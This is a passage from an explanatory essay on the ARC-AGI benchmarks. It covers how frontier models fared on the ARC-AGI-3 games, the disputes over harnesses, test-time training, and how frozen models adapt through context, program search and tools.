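Both models also mistook the new games for existing ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a simulation of falling sand or as Flood-It, a game about spreading colours. It treated another game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks, when the task was to combine keys. Because of these superficial similarities, it used its actions to test the wrong rules. These mistakes resemble the errors on altered tasks, where GPT-4 decoded a cipher into a fluent but incorrect sentence, and they support Chollet's description of models as retrieving the nearest stored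 template.

A model could complete a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake did not matter. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept acting on the same theory until the run ended.

Opus 4.7 settled on explanations quickly and held on to wrong ones, while GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including some correct ones, but often failed to act on them. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so the foundation based this part of the analysis on separate runs with prompts to describe its thinking.

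The standard harness may have caused some of these failures. OpenAI found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, or about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning may appear to have learned nothing from the last level.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose quickly from July 2026. Unless marked otherwise in the table, scores are from the semi-private games. A "provider's harness" uses the memory features that a model's developer offers to all its customers, such as keeping past reasoning and summarising old material.

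| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Provider's | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's | 99.9% |
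| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | 49.8% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider's | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider's | 100% |

OpenAI's score of 38.3% led to a dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two results used different games and harnesses. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Chollet responded that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, if testers reported the settings and the cost.

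He had reason to be wary of specialised harnesses. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. In a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of that success evidently came from strategies the researchers had supplied, which did not carry over to the other game.

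Better harnesses explain only part of the rise. On the standard harness, OpenAI's models still went from under 1% in the spring to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. Models this capable also need not be secret or extremely expensive to run. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using a system that could run offline, although nobody claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize. Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics processor. It had no training on the test games and recorded confirmed and rejected rules in files as it played.

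The September result is the most informative because the foundation also examined how GPT-6 Astra played. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 98.6% with the provider's harness and the highest reasoning setting. In that setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in their actions even after models learned to finish the games, but it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better.

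GPT-6 Astra also wrote notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed in order the changes to make to coloured mechanisms on the screen. Opus 4.7 had noticed separate effects in cd82 but never combined them, whereas GPT-6 Astra turned such effects into rules and used them to plan several moves ahead.

The human comparison has limits. The players were unselected members of the public with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, and they earned $5 for each game they finished, which encouraged speed more than using few actions. Trying a key to see what happens takes one action and perhaps half a second, while a model can think for much longer before it acts. However, the baseline excludes players who failed the level, so GPT-6 Astra was compared only with those who had understood it. A fairer test might pay people to use few actions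 and give them paper and more time. This would probably narrow the gap, but the model used about half as many actions as the players, and patience alone might not close it.

People are still cheaper than the models. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus the bonus for finishing. The run with the standard harness cost more, about $26,000, and scored much lower. These prices matter to anyone who wants to use such a system, but they are little help in judging whether it had memorised anything. The cost of a given level of ability has fallen fast. In December 2024, o3 cost $4,560 per puzzle to reach 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and a year later Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 each.

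### Whether the games were really new

Developers could train their models specifically for ARC-AGI-3, as they may have done for the puzzles. The foundation's studio and its partners produced 414 candidate games, and an AI company could have its models write and play many thousands more. The foundation excludes specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard "to the extent possible", but it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data. The semi-private games have also passed through the companies' servers, which creates a small risk of leaks.

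Some evidence counts against a simple leak. The competition entries did well on the fully private games, which never reach those servers, although the entries' builders had prepared for this kind of game. Models have also won games outside the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and players had written a lot about the original.

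Other models' scores suggest that skill at ARC's grid puzzles does not automatically carry over to its games. In ARC Prize's results table, which does not label the harness, Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. The games require exploration and memory that the puzzles do not, so a model could be good at inferring rules in general and still do badly on them. But if practice on grids had given these models a broad ability to adapt, one might expect higher scores on the games. The puzzle scores seem to reflect both real rule-finding and familiarity with the format.

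Nobody outside the companies can establish that the hidden games were novel tasks for GPT-6 Astra by the strict definition. They were at least new combinations of rules, and the model had to discover the rules and the goal during play. Memorised answers can't explain its success, and a single template for "playing ARC games" would have to be so general that it amounted to a method of learning new games. Patel's suggestion that broad training can produce efficient learning looks much stronger than it did when GPT-4o scored 5% on grids. Chollet's point that the learning has to happen at test time also holds, because the model could not have played well without forming and revising rules during play.

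The games still cover a narrow kind of novelty. ARC Prize acknowledges that their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and that their goals are closed-ended, so each level has a definite end. A player of ARC-AGI-3 gets an immediate and reliable response to every action, and needs to remember what it has learned for one game at most. An employee dealing with a new tax form may get a different response from each inspector, wait weeks for it and never learn whether another approach would have worked. The results therefore don't address Patel's complaint that a model fails to improve over six months in a job.

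### Chollet's changing assessment and ARC-AGI-4

After o3, Chollet accepted that reasoning models could adapt to new tasks but argued that this ability depended on what the models knew. In their January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI could reliably automate a field if the model had enough knowledge of it and there was a way to check the answers. By contrast, they described human reasoning as not bound to knowledge in the same way. They also described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction.

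The contrast with people is overstated, since chess players and doctors also reason much better about familiar cases. ARC-AGI-3 was a reasonable test of the claim about models because its designers had removed as much useful prior knowledge as they could. The foundation's post on GPT-6 Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, concludes that the model "clears this bar". It calls the result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not AGI. Either the developers somehow gave the model broad knowledge of such games, or models can now reason well with little relevant knowledge. If the second is true, Chollet and his co-workers would have to revise the view they held in January.

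ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from single digits to over 90% in about 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. Critics could say that the standard moves each time a model meets it, but Chollet had always said that solving the benchmark would not prove that AGI had arrived. In December 2024 he wrote that people will know AGI exists when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, a criterion that implies a series of tests.

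The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on the "invention gap", with tasks that require a new idea rather than the use of known ones. Inventing an idea is harder than finding a rule, and ordinary people may not do it easily. If most people also fail the new tasks, a low score for AI will show that invention is difficult but will not meet the criterion Chollet set in 2024.

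## Updating the weights for each new task

Before commercial models could solve many of ARC's puzzles, small teams did fairly well by training a model on each puzzle as it arrived. This form of test-time training uses each puzzle's few examples as a small training set.

### Making a training set from three examples

The invented puzzle with three pairs of grids, whose rule was to keep the largest shape, can show how this works. A system that follows Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, would go through these steps:

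1. Hide the output of pair 3 and have the model predict it from pairs 1 and 2. Do the same for the other two pairs. This gives three practice puzzles with known answers, or six if the system also swaps the order of the visible pairs.
2. Rotate or mirror all the grids of a practice puzzle in the same way. A square grid has eight orientations, so there are now 48 practice puzzles. Recolouring the grids produces many more, and Akyürek and colleagues stopped at 250.
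3. Attach a small set of new weights to the model, freeze the original ones and train the new ones on the practice puzzles.
4. Show the adapted model all three pairs and the test grid. Repeat this with rotated and mirrored versions, turn the answers back, and submit the two that come up most often.
5. Delete the new weights.

Leaving out a pair exposes rules that fit only some of the examples. "Erase single cells" fits pairs 1 and 2 but gives the wrong output for pair 3, so training on the practice puzzle that leaves out pair 3 makes this rule less likely. The transformations add variety. In a mirror image, pair 1's input 2200 / 2000 / 0003 / 0100 becomes 0022 / 0002 / 3000 / 0010, and a model that had learned to copy the top-left corner would fail.

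For the practice puzzle that hides pair 3, training reduces this loss, where x is an input grid and y an output grid:

loss = −log p(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) − log p(y₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃)

The second term is about 2.3 if the model gives the correct hidden grid a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. The first term trains the model on a visible pair as well. The formula omits y₁ because nobody can infer the rule before seeing one complete pair.

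The new weights are usually a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a table W of about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two smaller tables, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, they contain about a million weights in total, or 6% as many as W. Training them takes less memory than training W, and deleting them restores the original model exactly.

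### Earlier forms of the idea

In 1992, Bottou and Vapnik proposed a related method, "local learning", which fits a separate model to the training examples nearest to each question. In dynamic evaluation, which Krause and colleagues described in 2018, a language model keeps training on the text it has just read, so by the middle of a novel it has adjusted to the author's style and the characters' names.

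In 2020, Sun and colleagues used the name "test-time training" for a method that helps image classifiers handle unfamiliar kinds of picture. A new picture has no label, so the method rotates it and trains the network to recognise the rotation, which also adjusts the layers that the classifier uses. Hardt and Sun (2024) adapted language models by fine-tuning them on passages from the training data that resembled the prompt. ARC puzzles provide more useful training data than either of these methods had, because they come with solved examples.

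Jack Cole and his team brought the method to ARC. In 2024, Patel and Chollet discussed the team's entry, which scored 35%. Akyürek and colleagues later measured how much updating the weights improved their own systems.

### How much the updates add

Akyürek and colleagues first tested variants of the method on 80 puzzles from the public validation set of ARC-AGI-1, using a billion-weight Llama model they had already fine-tuned on other ARC-style puzzles.

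| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the outputs of visible pairs | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single pairs, with no examples in the prompt | 18 |
| No rotated, mirrored or recoloured puzzles | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The transformations mattered most, and people chose them. They gave the system useful knowledge about the test by including rotations, since ARC rules usually still hold when a puzzle is rotated. The format of the practice puzzles also mattered. Training on single pairs teaches the model to turn one grid into another, whereas training on the leave-one-out puzzles teaches it to find a rule from examples in its prompt, as the test requires. Test-time training therefore seems to work partly by improving in-context learning on the task, rather than replacing it.

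On all 400 validation puzzles, the score of a version with 8 billion weights rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. Voting across transformed versions of each puzzle also contributed to the higher score, so the updates may not account for the whole gain. BARC, a model that Li and colleagues had trained for ARC, scored 53.0% with the researchers' method, up from 39.3% with a simpler form of test-time training.

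They then combined this system with program synthesis, in which a model writes many candidate programs and keeps those that reproduce the example outputs. The combination scored 61.9%, slightly above the human average of 60.2% but far below the best person's 97.8%. An ensemble they submitted for the semi-private test scored only 47.5%. They suggest this is because the semi-private puzzles differ more from the training data. They acknowledge that they tuned their settings on the 80 development puzzles, which belong to the public set, and that Llama may have seen the public puzzles in pre-training.

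Akyürek and colleagues ran a second experiment without practice puzzles. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied tasks, mostly in words, such as closing brackets correctly or putting adjectives in their usual order. They gave an ordinary Llama model ten examples of each task, with no special training beforehand, and the only transformation they used was reordering the examples. The model averaged 50.5% with the examples in its prompt and 57.8% after test-time training on them. Training on the examples separately gave only 51.5%.

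The gain was uneven. Scores rose by at least two percentage points on twelve tasks and fell by at least that much on two. The model did much better at closing brackets, but its accuracy at evaluating expressions such as "not (True and False)" fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The researchers suspect that updating the weights helps with regular patterns more than with step-by-step calculation, but they haven't established the reason. Their models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the experiments don't show how much the method would help a reasoning model.

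### The contest winners and their practice puzzles

Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training for the winning scores in both the 2024 and 2025 ARC contests. The ARChitects won in 2024 on ARC-AGI-1. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won in 2025 on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using a model that NVIDIA says has 4 billion weights. The team built on the ARChitects' earlier system. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new model that fills in and revises a whole grid instead of writing it cell by cell. Cole's team, MindsAI, came third with 12.64%.

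NVARC also relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, which its makers generated for training before the contest. Its high score could therefore come from adapting to each hidden puzzle or from having practised on similar ones. Akyürek and colleagues' results give some idea of how much each contributes. They fine-tuned their models on new examples of the public training puzzles, and on puzzles from 6,426 small programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written. The larger model still scored only 18.3% before test-time training, so practice alone was not enough. More practice did not always help either, as the final score was better when they left out the puzzles from GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

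NVARC's failures also differed from those of a system with no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, which searches for short programs that explain a puzzle. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. The two systems combined scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with 24.03% for NVARC's winning entry. Even after updating its weights, NVARC evidently missed some rules that a cheap search could find.

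### Small networks trained from scratch

Some networks are trained without any text, so their results show what a system can do without a language model's broad knowledge. The smallest, CompressARC by Liao and Gu, has 76,000 weights. It starts with random weights for each puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card, and produces one answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

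CompressARC relies on the minimum description length principle, which Chollet also used to explain grokking. The network learns to reproduce the puzzle's grids while a penalty limits how much information it can use, which pushes it towards a short description of them. It then fills in the missing grid to fit this description. It has no training data, but its design contains knowledge about grids, including some of their symmetries.

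The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights in only two layers. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It gets more out of a small network by using it repeatedly:

1. The network receives the question x, a draft answer y and a set of working notes z, all as lists of numbers.
2. It revises z six times, then uses z to revise y.
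3. It does this three times to complete a round, and goes through up to 16 rounds.

That makes as many as 336 passes through the same two layers. However, the recursion may not be essential. mdlARC, a small transformer without a loop, nearly matched the Tiny Recursive Model after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, according to its developer's write-up, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*.

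Chollet and colleagues describe these small networks as doing all their important task-specific training at test time. This is true of CompressARC but misleading for the other two, which learn from many puzzles together. mdlARC trains on about a thousand puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not the hidden answers. When its developer trained it on each test puzzle separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. Two quite different networks solved about a fifth of the puzzles by training only on the puzzle being solved, and mdlARC needed other puzzles for more than half of its score.

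Both mdlARC and the Tiny Recursive Model also give each puzzle its own embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns for that puzzle and looks up by the puzzle's label. Without these embeddings, mdlARC scored 24%. mdlARC's developer objects to calling the Tiny Recursive Model a 7-million-weight network, because its embeddings contain more than 100 million additional weights and make it more like a lookup table. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) also raises the question of whether the model's success reflects general reasoning or features of the dataset. The embeddings store something about each puzzle, but they can't store the hidden answers, because the network never receives them. They probably work like the adapter in test-time training, storing what the network has inferred from the examples.

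The table compares how much each system was trained. All the scores are for ARC-AGI-1, but the systems used different amounts of compute and different voting methods.

| System | Weights | Other ARC-style puzzles used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | None | 20% |
| mdlARC, one puzzle at a time | – | None | 20% |
| mdlARC, all puzzles together | – | About 1,000 | 44% |
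| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million, plus embeddings | Public puzzles, with many transformed copies | 45% |
| Hu's vision model | 18 million | ARC puzzles only | 54.5% |
| Akyürek and colleagues' method with BARC | 8 billion | Large synthetic collections | 53.0% |

*ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treats each puzzle as a picture to transform. It trains a network on other puzzles, then adapts it to each test puzzle. The network did about as well as a language model more than 400 times its size, so pre-training on text seems to contribute little to solving this kind of puzzle, and much less than training on other grids.

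Practice and adaptation can also depend on each other. *arc tiny transformer models* reports that a network with 50 million weights, trained on 3 billion tokens, solved 9% of the public puzzles when it answered directly. With test-time training and voting over 128 transformed attempts per puzzle, it solved 47.75%. An unknown part of this increase comes from the voting.

Training beforehand can also save time during the test. The original Tiny Recursive Model needed far more computing than the 2025 contest allowed. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) therefore trained a copy on 1,280 public puzzles for 48 hours on four powerful processors, leaving only a shorter period of fine-tuning for the contest. According to *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, a model that scored about 10% on the public puzzles scored 6.67% on the semi-private ones with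 this method. The 76-million-weight network of 2026 did much better on ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal does not report how much of its training took place during the test.

### Why specialising can help with familiar tasks

Test-time training helps even on familiar tasks, and even when the model trains only on data it has already seen. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, suggest that this is because models are too small to handle everything well at once, and test-time training lets a model use its limited capacity for the current task.

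Suppose a model predicts taxi fares in two towns using a single weight, the price per mile. Rides cost £2 a mile in one town and £4 in the other. If the model is trained on equal numbers of rides from both, the weight settles at £3, and the model predicts £30 for a ten-mile ride that costs £20 or £40. Test-time training would find a few past rides from similar addresses and move the weight to £2 or £4. The prediction would then be right, although the model would have learned no new facts and would be worse at predicting fares in the other town. A model that could store both prices would not need the adjustment.

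Hübotter and colleagues assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in a space with d₂ dimensions, but that the world contains a much larger number of concepts, d₁. The concepts have to overlap, so they interfere with one another. In a simple case that the paper constructs, the average error of a single model for everything is

error = 1 − d₂/d₁

With 4,096 concepts and 512 dimensions, the error is 0.875, hardly better than the error of 1 for a model that always answers zero. A model adapted to k similar examples does much better under the paper's assumptions. If only s concepts matter for each example and σ² measures the noise in the data, its error is at most proportional to

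σ² · s · log(d₁/s) / k

The total number of concepts now has only a small effect because it appears inside a logarithm. The proof assumes that a few concepts are enough to explain all the examples near a question. Hübotter and colleagues tested this assumption on photographs. About 180 concepts were active among the 50 nearest neighbours of a typical photograph, but a classifier restricted to about 40 of them worked just as well.

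The gains in their image tests were small. Training the last layer on each picture's neighbours raised accuracy from 78.3% to 79.4% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and from 98.6% to 99.0% on handwritten digits. The adapted copies of the model also lost general ability. Ten of the digit copies, each tested on the whole test set, averaged only 36% accuracy.

The method also improved how well Qwen models of up to 7 billion weights predicted ordinary text, using 50 similar passages from a large text collection. In all three settings, the advantage shrank as the models grew, which agrees with the theory and suggests that the largest commercial models would gain less from specialising in familiar tasks. The study deliberately left out unfamiliar tasks, so it doesn't show that these models would gain little on those.

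Hübotter and colleagues believe that test-time training adjusts how a model uses concepts it already has and does not discover new ones. Their image experiments changed only the last layer, so they could hardly have shown anything else. But if this view is right, the method would help most in the world of a hundred operations when a task combines known operations in an unfamiliar way, and a new operation would remain difficult. CompressARC is a partial counterexample, since it starts with no learned concepts and still solves some puzzles, though its designers built a good deal into it.

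### Beyond puzzles

In ARC-style test-time training, people decide how to turn a few examples into practice material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a method that leaves this decision to the model. Given a passage, the model writes its own training notes, such as a list of things the passage implies. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on the notes and tests it on questions about the passage. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write the kinds of notes that led to the best results. For ARC puzzles, the model instead chooses how to transform the examples and which training settings to use. Learning to make these choices requires tasks with known answers, so some of the work moves from test time to an earlier stage of training.

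Other researchers have tried to train models without known answers. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo and colleagues had a model answer each test question many times, treated the most common answer as correct, and used reinforcement learning to reward attempts that matched it. If 40% of a model's attempts give the right answer and the rest are scattered over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right, and training can make single attempts more reliable. But if 40% agree on the same wrong answer and only 30% are right, training reinforces the mistake. The method can therefore help a model do consistently what it could already do some of the time, but it has no direct way to correct a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one.

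Some problems provide a better signal because a computer can score any proposed solution. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single such problem, for example making a program run as fast as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average score over many problems. Here the model needs only one excellent solution and doesn't have to stay good at anything else, so the training favours attempts that might lead to a new best score. This extreme specialisation suits research problems where the answer is unknown but proposed solutions are easy to check.

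A model can also train on a long document while reading it. A standard transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text grows. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model looks back over only a limited stretch of text and keeps training some of its weights to predict the document it is reading. The weights then hold a compressed record of the earlier pages, much as in dynamic evaluation. This keeps the computation per token steady, but compression loses details, so a model that can look back at the full text is better at finding one exact phrase.

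### Costs and conditions

Test-time training is slow compared with simply running a model. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one data-centre processor for 100 puzzles, or roughly seven minutes each, which is acceptable in a contest but too slow for a conversation. A company that serves millions of people with the same weights would also have to create and keep track of a separate adapter for every task. This extra work is easier to justify when a customer has one valuable problem, or thousands of cases of the same new task.

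The method also needs reliable training examples. An ARC puzzle comes with several solved examples, but a person who asks for help with a new tax form may have none. Even with examples, the system has to identify which changes to them leave the rule intact. For the invented operation ◊, it could turn 14 ◊ 23 = 73 into 23 ◊ 14 = 73, because ◊ involves addition and the order of the numbers doesn't matter. If ◊ had involved subtraction, this extra example would have trained the model on a wrong answer.

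By 2026, contestants could do very well on ARC-AGI-2 without updating the weights for each puzzle. Frieder's entry instead had agents write and test programs, and another agent revise their answers.

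## Adapting with the weights frozen, through context, reasoning and tools

In their 2024 interview, Chollet told Patel that a model with frozen weights is "not actually learning anything on the fly". Patel countered that Gemini 1.5 could translate a language using a grammar book and dictionary. He did not name the language, but it was Kalamang, which is spoken in Indonesian Papua and has almost no written texts. Patel said that a dictionary alone would not teach him to build Spanish sentences, and he took the result as evidence that pre-training had made the model better at learning.

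Chollet first replied that if Patel were right, language models would do well on ARC's puzzles, which need very little knowledge. They now do, so this argument supports Patel. Chollet also replied that Gemini had reused a template from its training data. This is harder to test, but researchers can remove parts of the book from the prompt and measure how much worse the translations become.

### What the grammar book taught

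Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the 500-page book's translated example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations, which make up about four-fifths of the text. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters and words each shared with a reference translation.

| Kalamang material in the prompt | Words in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
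|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Gemini learned mostly from the example sentences. Adding the explanations made little difference when it translated into English. Into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, including the whole book, the score rose with the share of the test's distinct words that the prompt contained. The explanations on their own roughly doubled the score, probably because they mention Kalamang words too. A small translation model fine-tuned on the example sentences for an hour on one graphics processor scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the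 whole book.

Patel's account of the result was therefore too generous. Gemini learned words and sentence patterns from examples, which is still in-context learning, but there is little sign that it applied rules it had read. Aycock and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model, so a stronger model might have got more from the explanations. Even Flash made some use of grammar on more suitable tasks. Adding a summary of the language's main features to the examples gave the best results at labelling the parts of Kalamang words and at telling real sentences from scrambled ones.

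In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) gave models a list of translation rules and no examples at all. They generated pairs of artificial languages with invented vocabularies, so the languages could not have been in any model's training data. Each rule gives the form of the same phrase in both languages. For English and Japanese, one rule would put the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. With the right word pairs, "I open the box" then becomes "watashi wa hako wo akemasu".

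GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, so it could translate from rules alone. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language would need. Word order made almost no difference, even when the object came first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. But GPT-5 did worse when the target language used Cyrillic letters instead of Latin ones, and worse still with Hebrew letters. The models' most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated.

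These results do not refute all of Chollet's second reply. The languages were new, but applying a written list of rules is a familiar procedure, and programming manuals define their languages with the same kind of grammar. By the strict definition, GPT-5 faced another case of a familiar task, although it had to use thousands of words of new information correctly.

### Writing and testing programs

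A translator with no Kalamang speaker at hand can't tell whether a sentence is right. An ARC puzzle is easier to check, because a program that expresses the right rule must reproduce every example. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used this to get much better results from GPT-4o without changing its weights. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes the method:

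1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as pictures and text, along with worked solutions to other puzzles. It reasons about the rule and writes a Python program for it. It does this about 5,000 times.
2. The harness runs every program on the example pairs.
3. It picks the 12 most promising programs, shows GPT-4o what each one produced, and asks for corrections. This gives about 3,000 more programs.
4. The programs that reproduce all the examples vote on the answer, and the harness submits the top three.

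In the invented puzzle whose rule was to keep the largest shape, a program that erased single cells would pass the first two pairs and fail the third. The harness would then show GPT-4o the two-cell shape the program failed to erase.

The method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles, or 48% with two attempts each. GPT-4o alone scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1 at the time. Doubling the number of programs added about three percentage points. Corrections were much more efficient, and Greenblatt estimated he would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% without them. He also spent six days improving the prompts and the way they displayed the grids, so he did some of the adapting himself. ARC Prize reports that his approach scored 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

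Greenblatt argued that the result is incompatible with Chollet's view that frozen models never learn during use. Anyone who holds that view must say either that a system can solve half of these puzzles without learning, or that the learning happens in choosing among several thousand programs. Greenblatt rejected the second option because the choice works only if the right program is among the candidates. In the world of a hundred operations, a set of 8,000 random five-operation chains would include the right one about once in 1.25 million sets. GPT-4o must have inferred a good deal from the examples to do so much better, although Greenblatt called its learning weak compared with a person's.

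Chollet could also claim some credit, since Greenblatt's system is fairly close to the hybrid of neural network and search he had recommended. The frozen model adapted its guesses to the puzzle, but it took search and checking to make them reliable enough to use.

Later systems repeated the correction step many times. ARC Prize made these "refinement loops" the theme of its 2025 review and said that "refinement is intelligence". This overstates what a loop can do by itself, because the loop needs some way to tell better answers from worse ones. Loops can also be expensive. Running Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 cost nearly 40 times as much with Poetiq's loop as without it.

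### Programs that model a whole game

The games of ARC-AGI-3 come with no examples, so a player has to gather evidence by acting. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which a frozen model decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes a program that predicts how each action will change the objects, and checks it against everything that has happened so far. Once the program matches that record, the model uses it to plan moves, and revises it when the game does something unexpected.

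For the paint game cd82, such a program might store the container's angle and predict which side the next colour will cover. The model could then try a hundred sequences of moves in the program without using any scored actions in the game.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% on the standard harness. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 98.98%. GPT-5.6 Sol's weights were the same in both cases, so the model could evidently do much more than it had shown on the standard harness.

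The Schema result is inflated for two reasons. Any game that scored below 80 got a second run with a stronger model or reasoning setting, and the higher score counted. Suppose a game is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on any run. Its average score is 80, but this rule raises it to 90 even if the second setup is no better. The designers could also study the public games while they built the harness, and ARC Prize's earlier experiment had shown that a harness built around some games may not help with others.

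The 2026 competition avoided the second problem by testing entries offline on hidden games, with one graphics processor and a nine-hour limit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports scores of only 1.21% for the winner of the first interim prize and 0.87% for the runner-up.

That first winner was the Duck, an entry from Tufa Labs, which went on to win the whole contest. It ran a Qwen model with 27 billion weights that could write code when useful, and it dropped its oldest messages to make room for new ones. ARC Prize reports that Tufa's hand-made tools lowered the score, and that the team credited its gains to better underlying models that could also process images. This contrasts with Schema. A harness can supply missing memory or a way to run code, but detailed advice about how to play may hinder a model that can work out its own approach.

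Frieder's entry shows how much performance can depend on everything around the model's original weights. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the same open model used by an entry that scored 16.53% on the hidden games. His agents tried a few actions at a time to test a specific idea about the rules. They saved their findings and reusable scripts in files that remained available when the context filled up and the harness started a new one.

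No weights changed in response to the test games. But Frieder selected two submissions, one for each track, and both used weights trained by reinforcement learning. One loaded them at the start, and the other switched to them after six hours. He also compressed the 176-billion-weight model, storing many of its weights in three bits each, so that it could run on the permitted hardware alongside several agents. He concludes that no single component explains the result. Faisal likewise credits the 2026 entries' progress to a combination of symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. In the dispute between Patel and Chollet, Frieder's entry counts as adaptation without weight updates during the test, but not as evidence that a model needs no practice beforehand.

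### What a model carries from one move to the next

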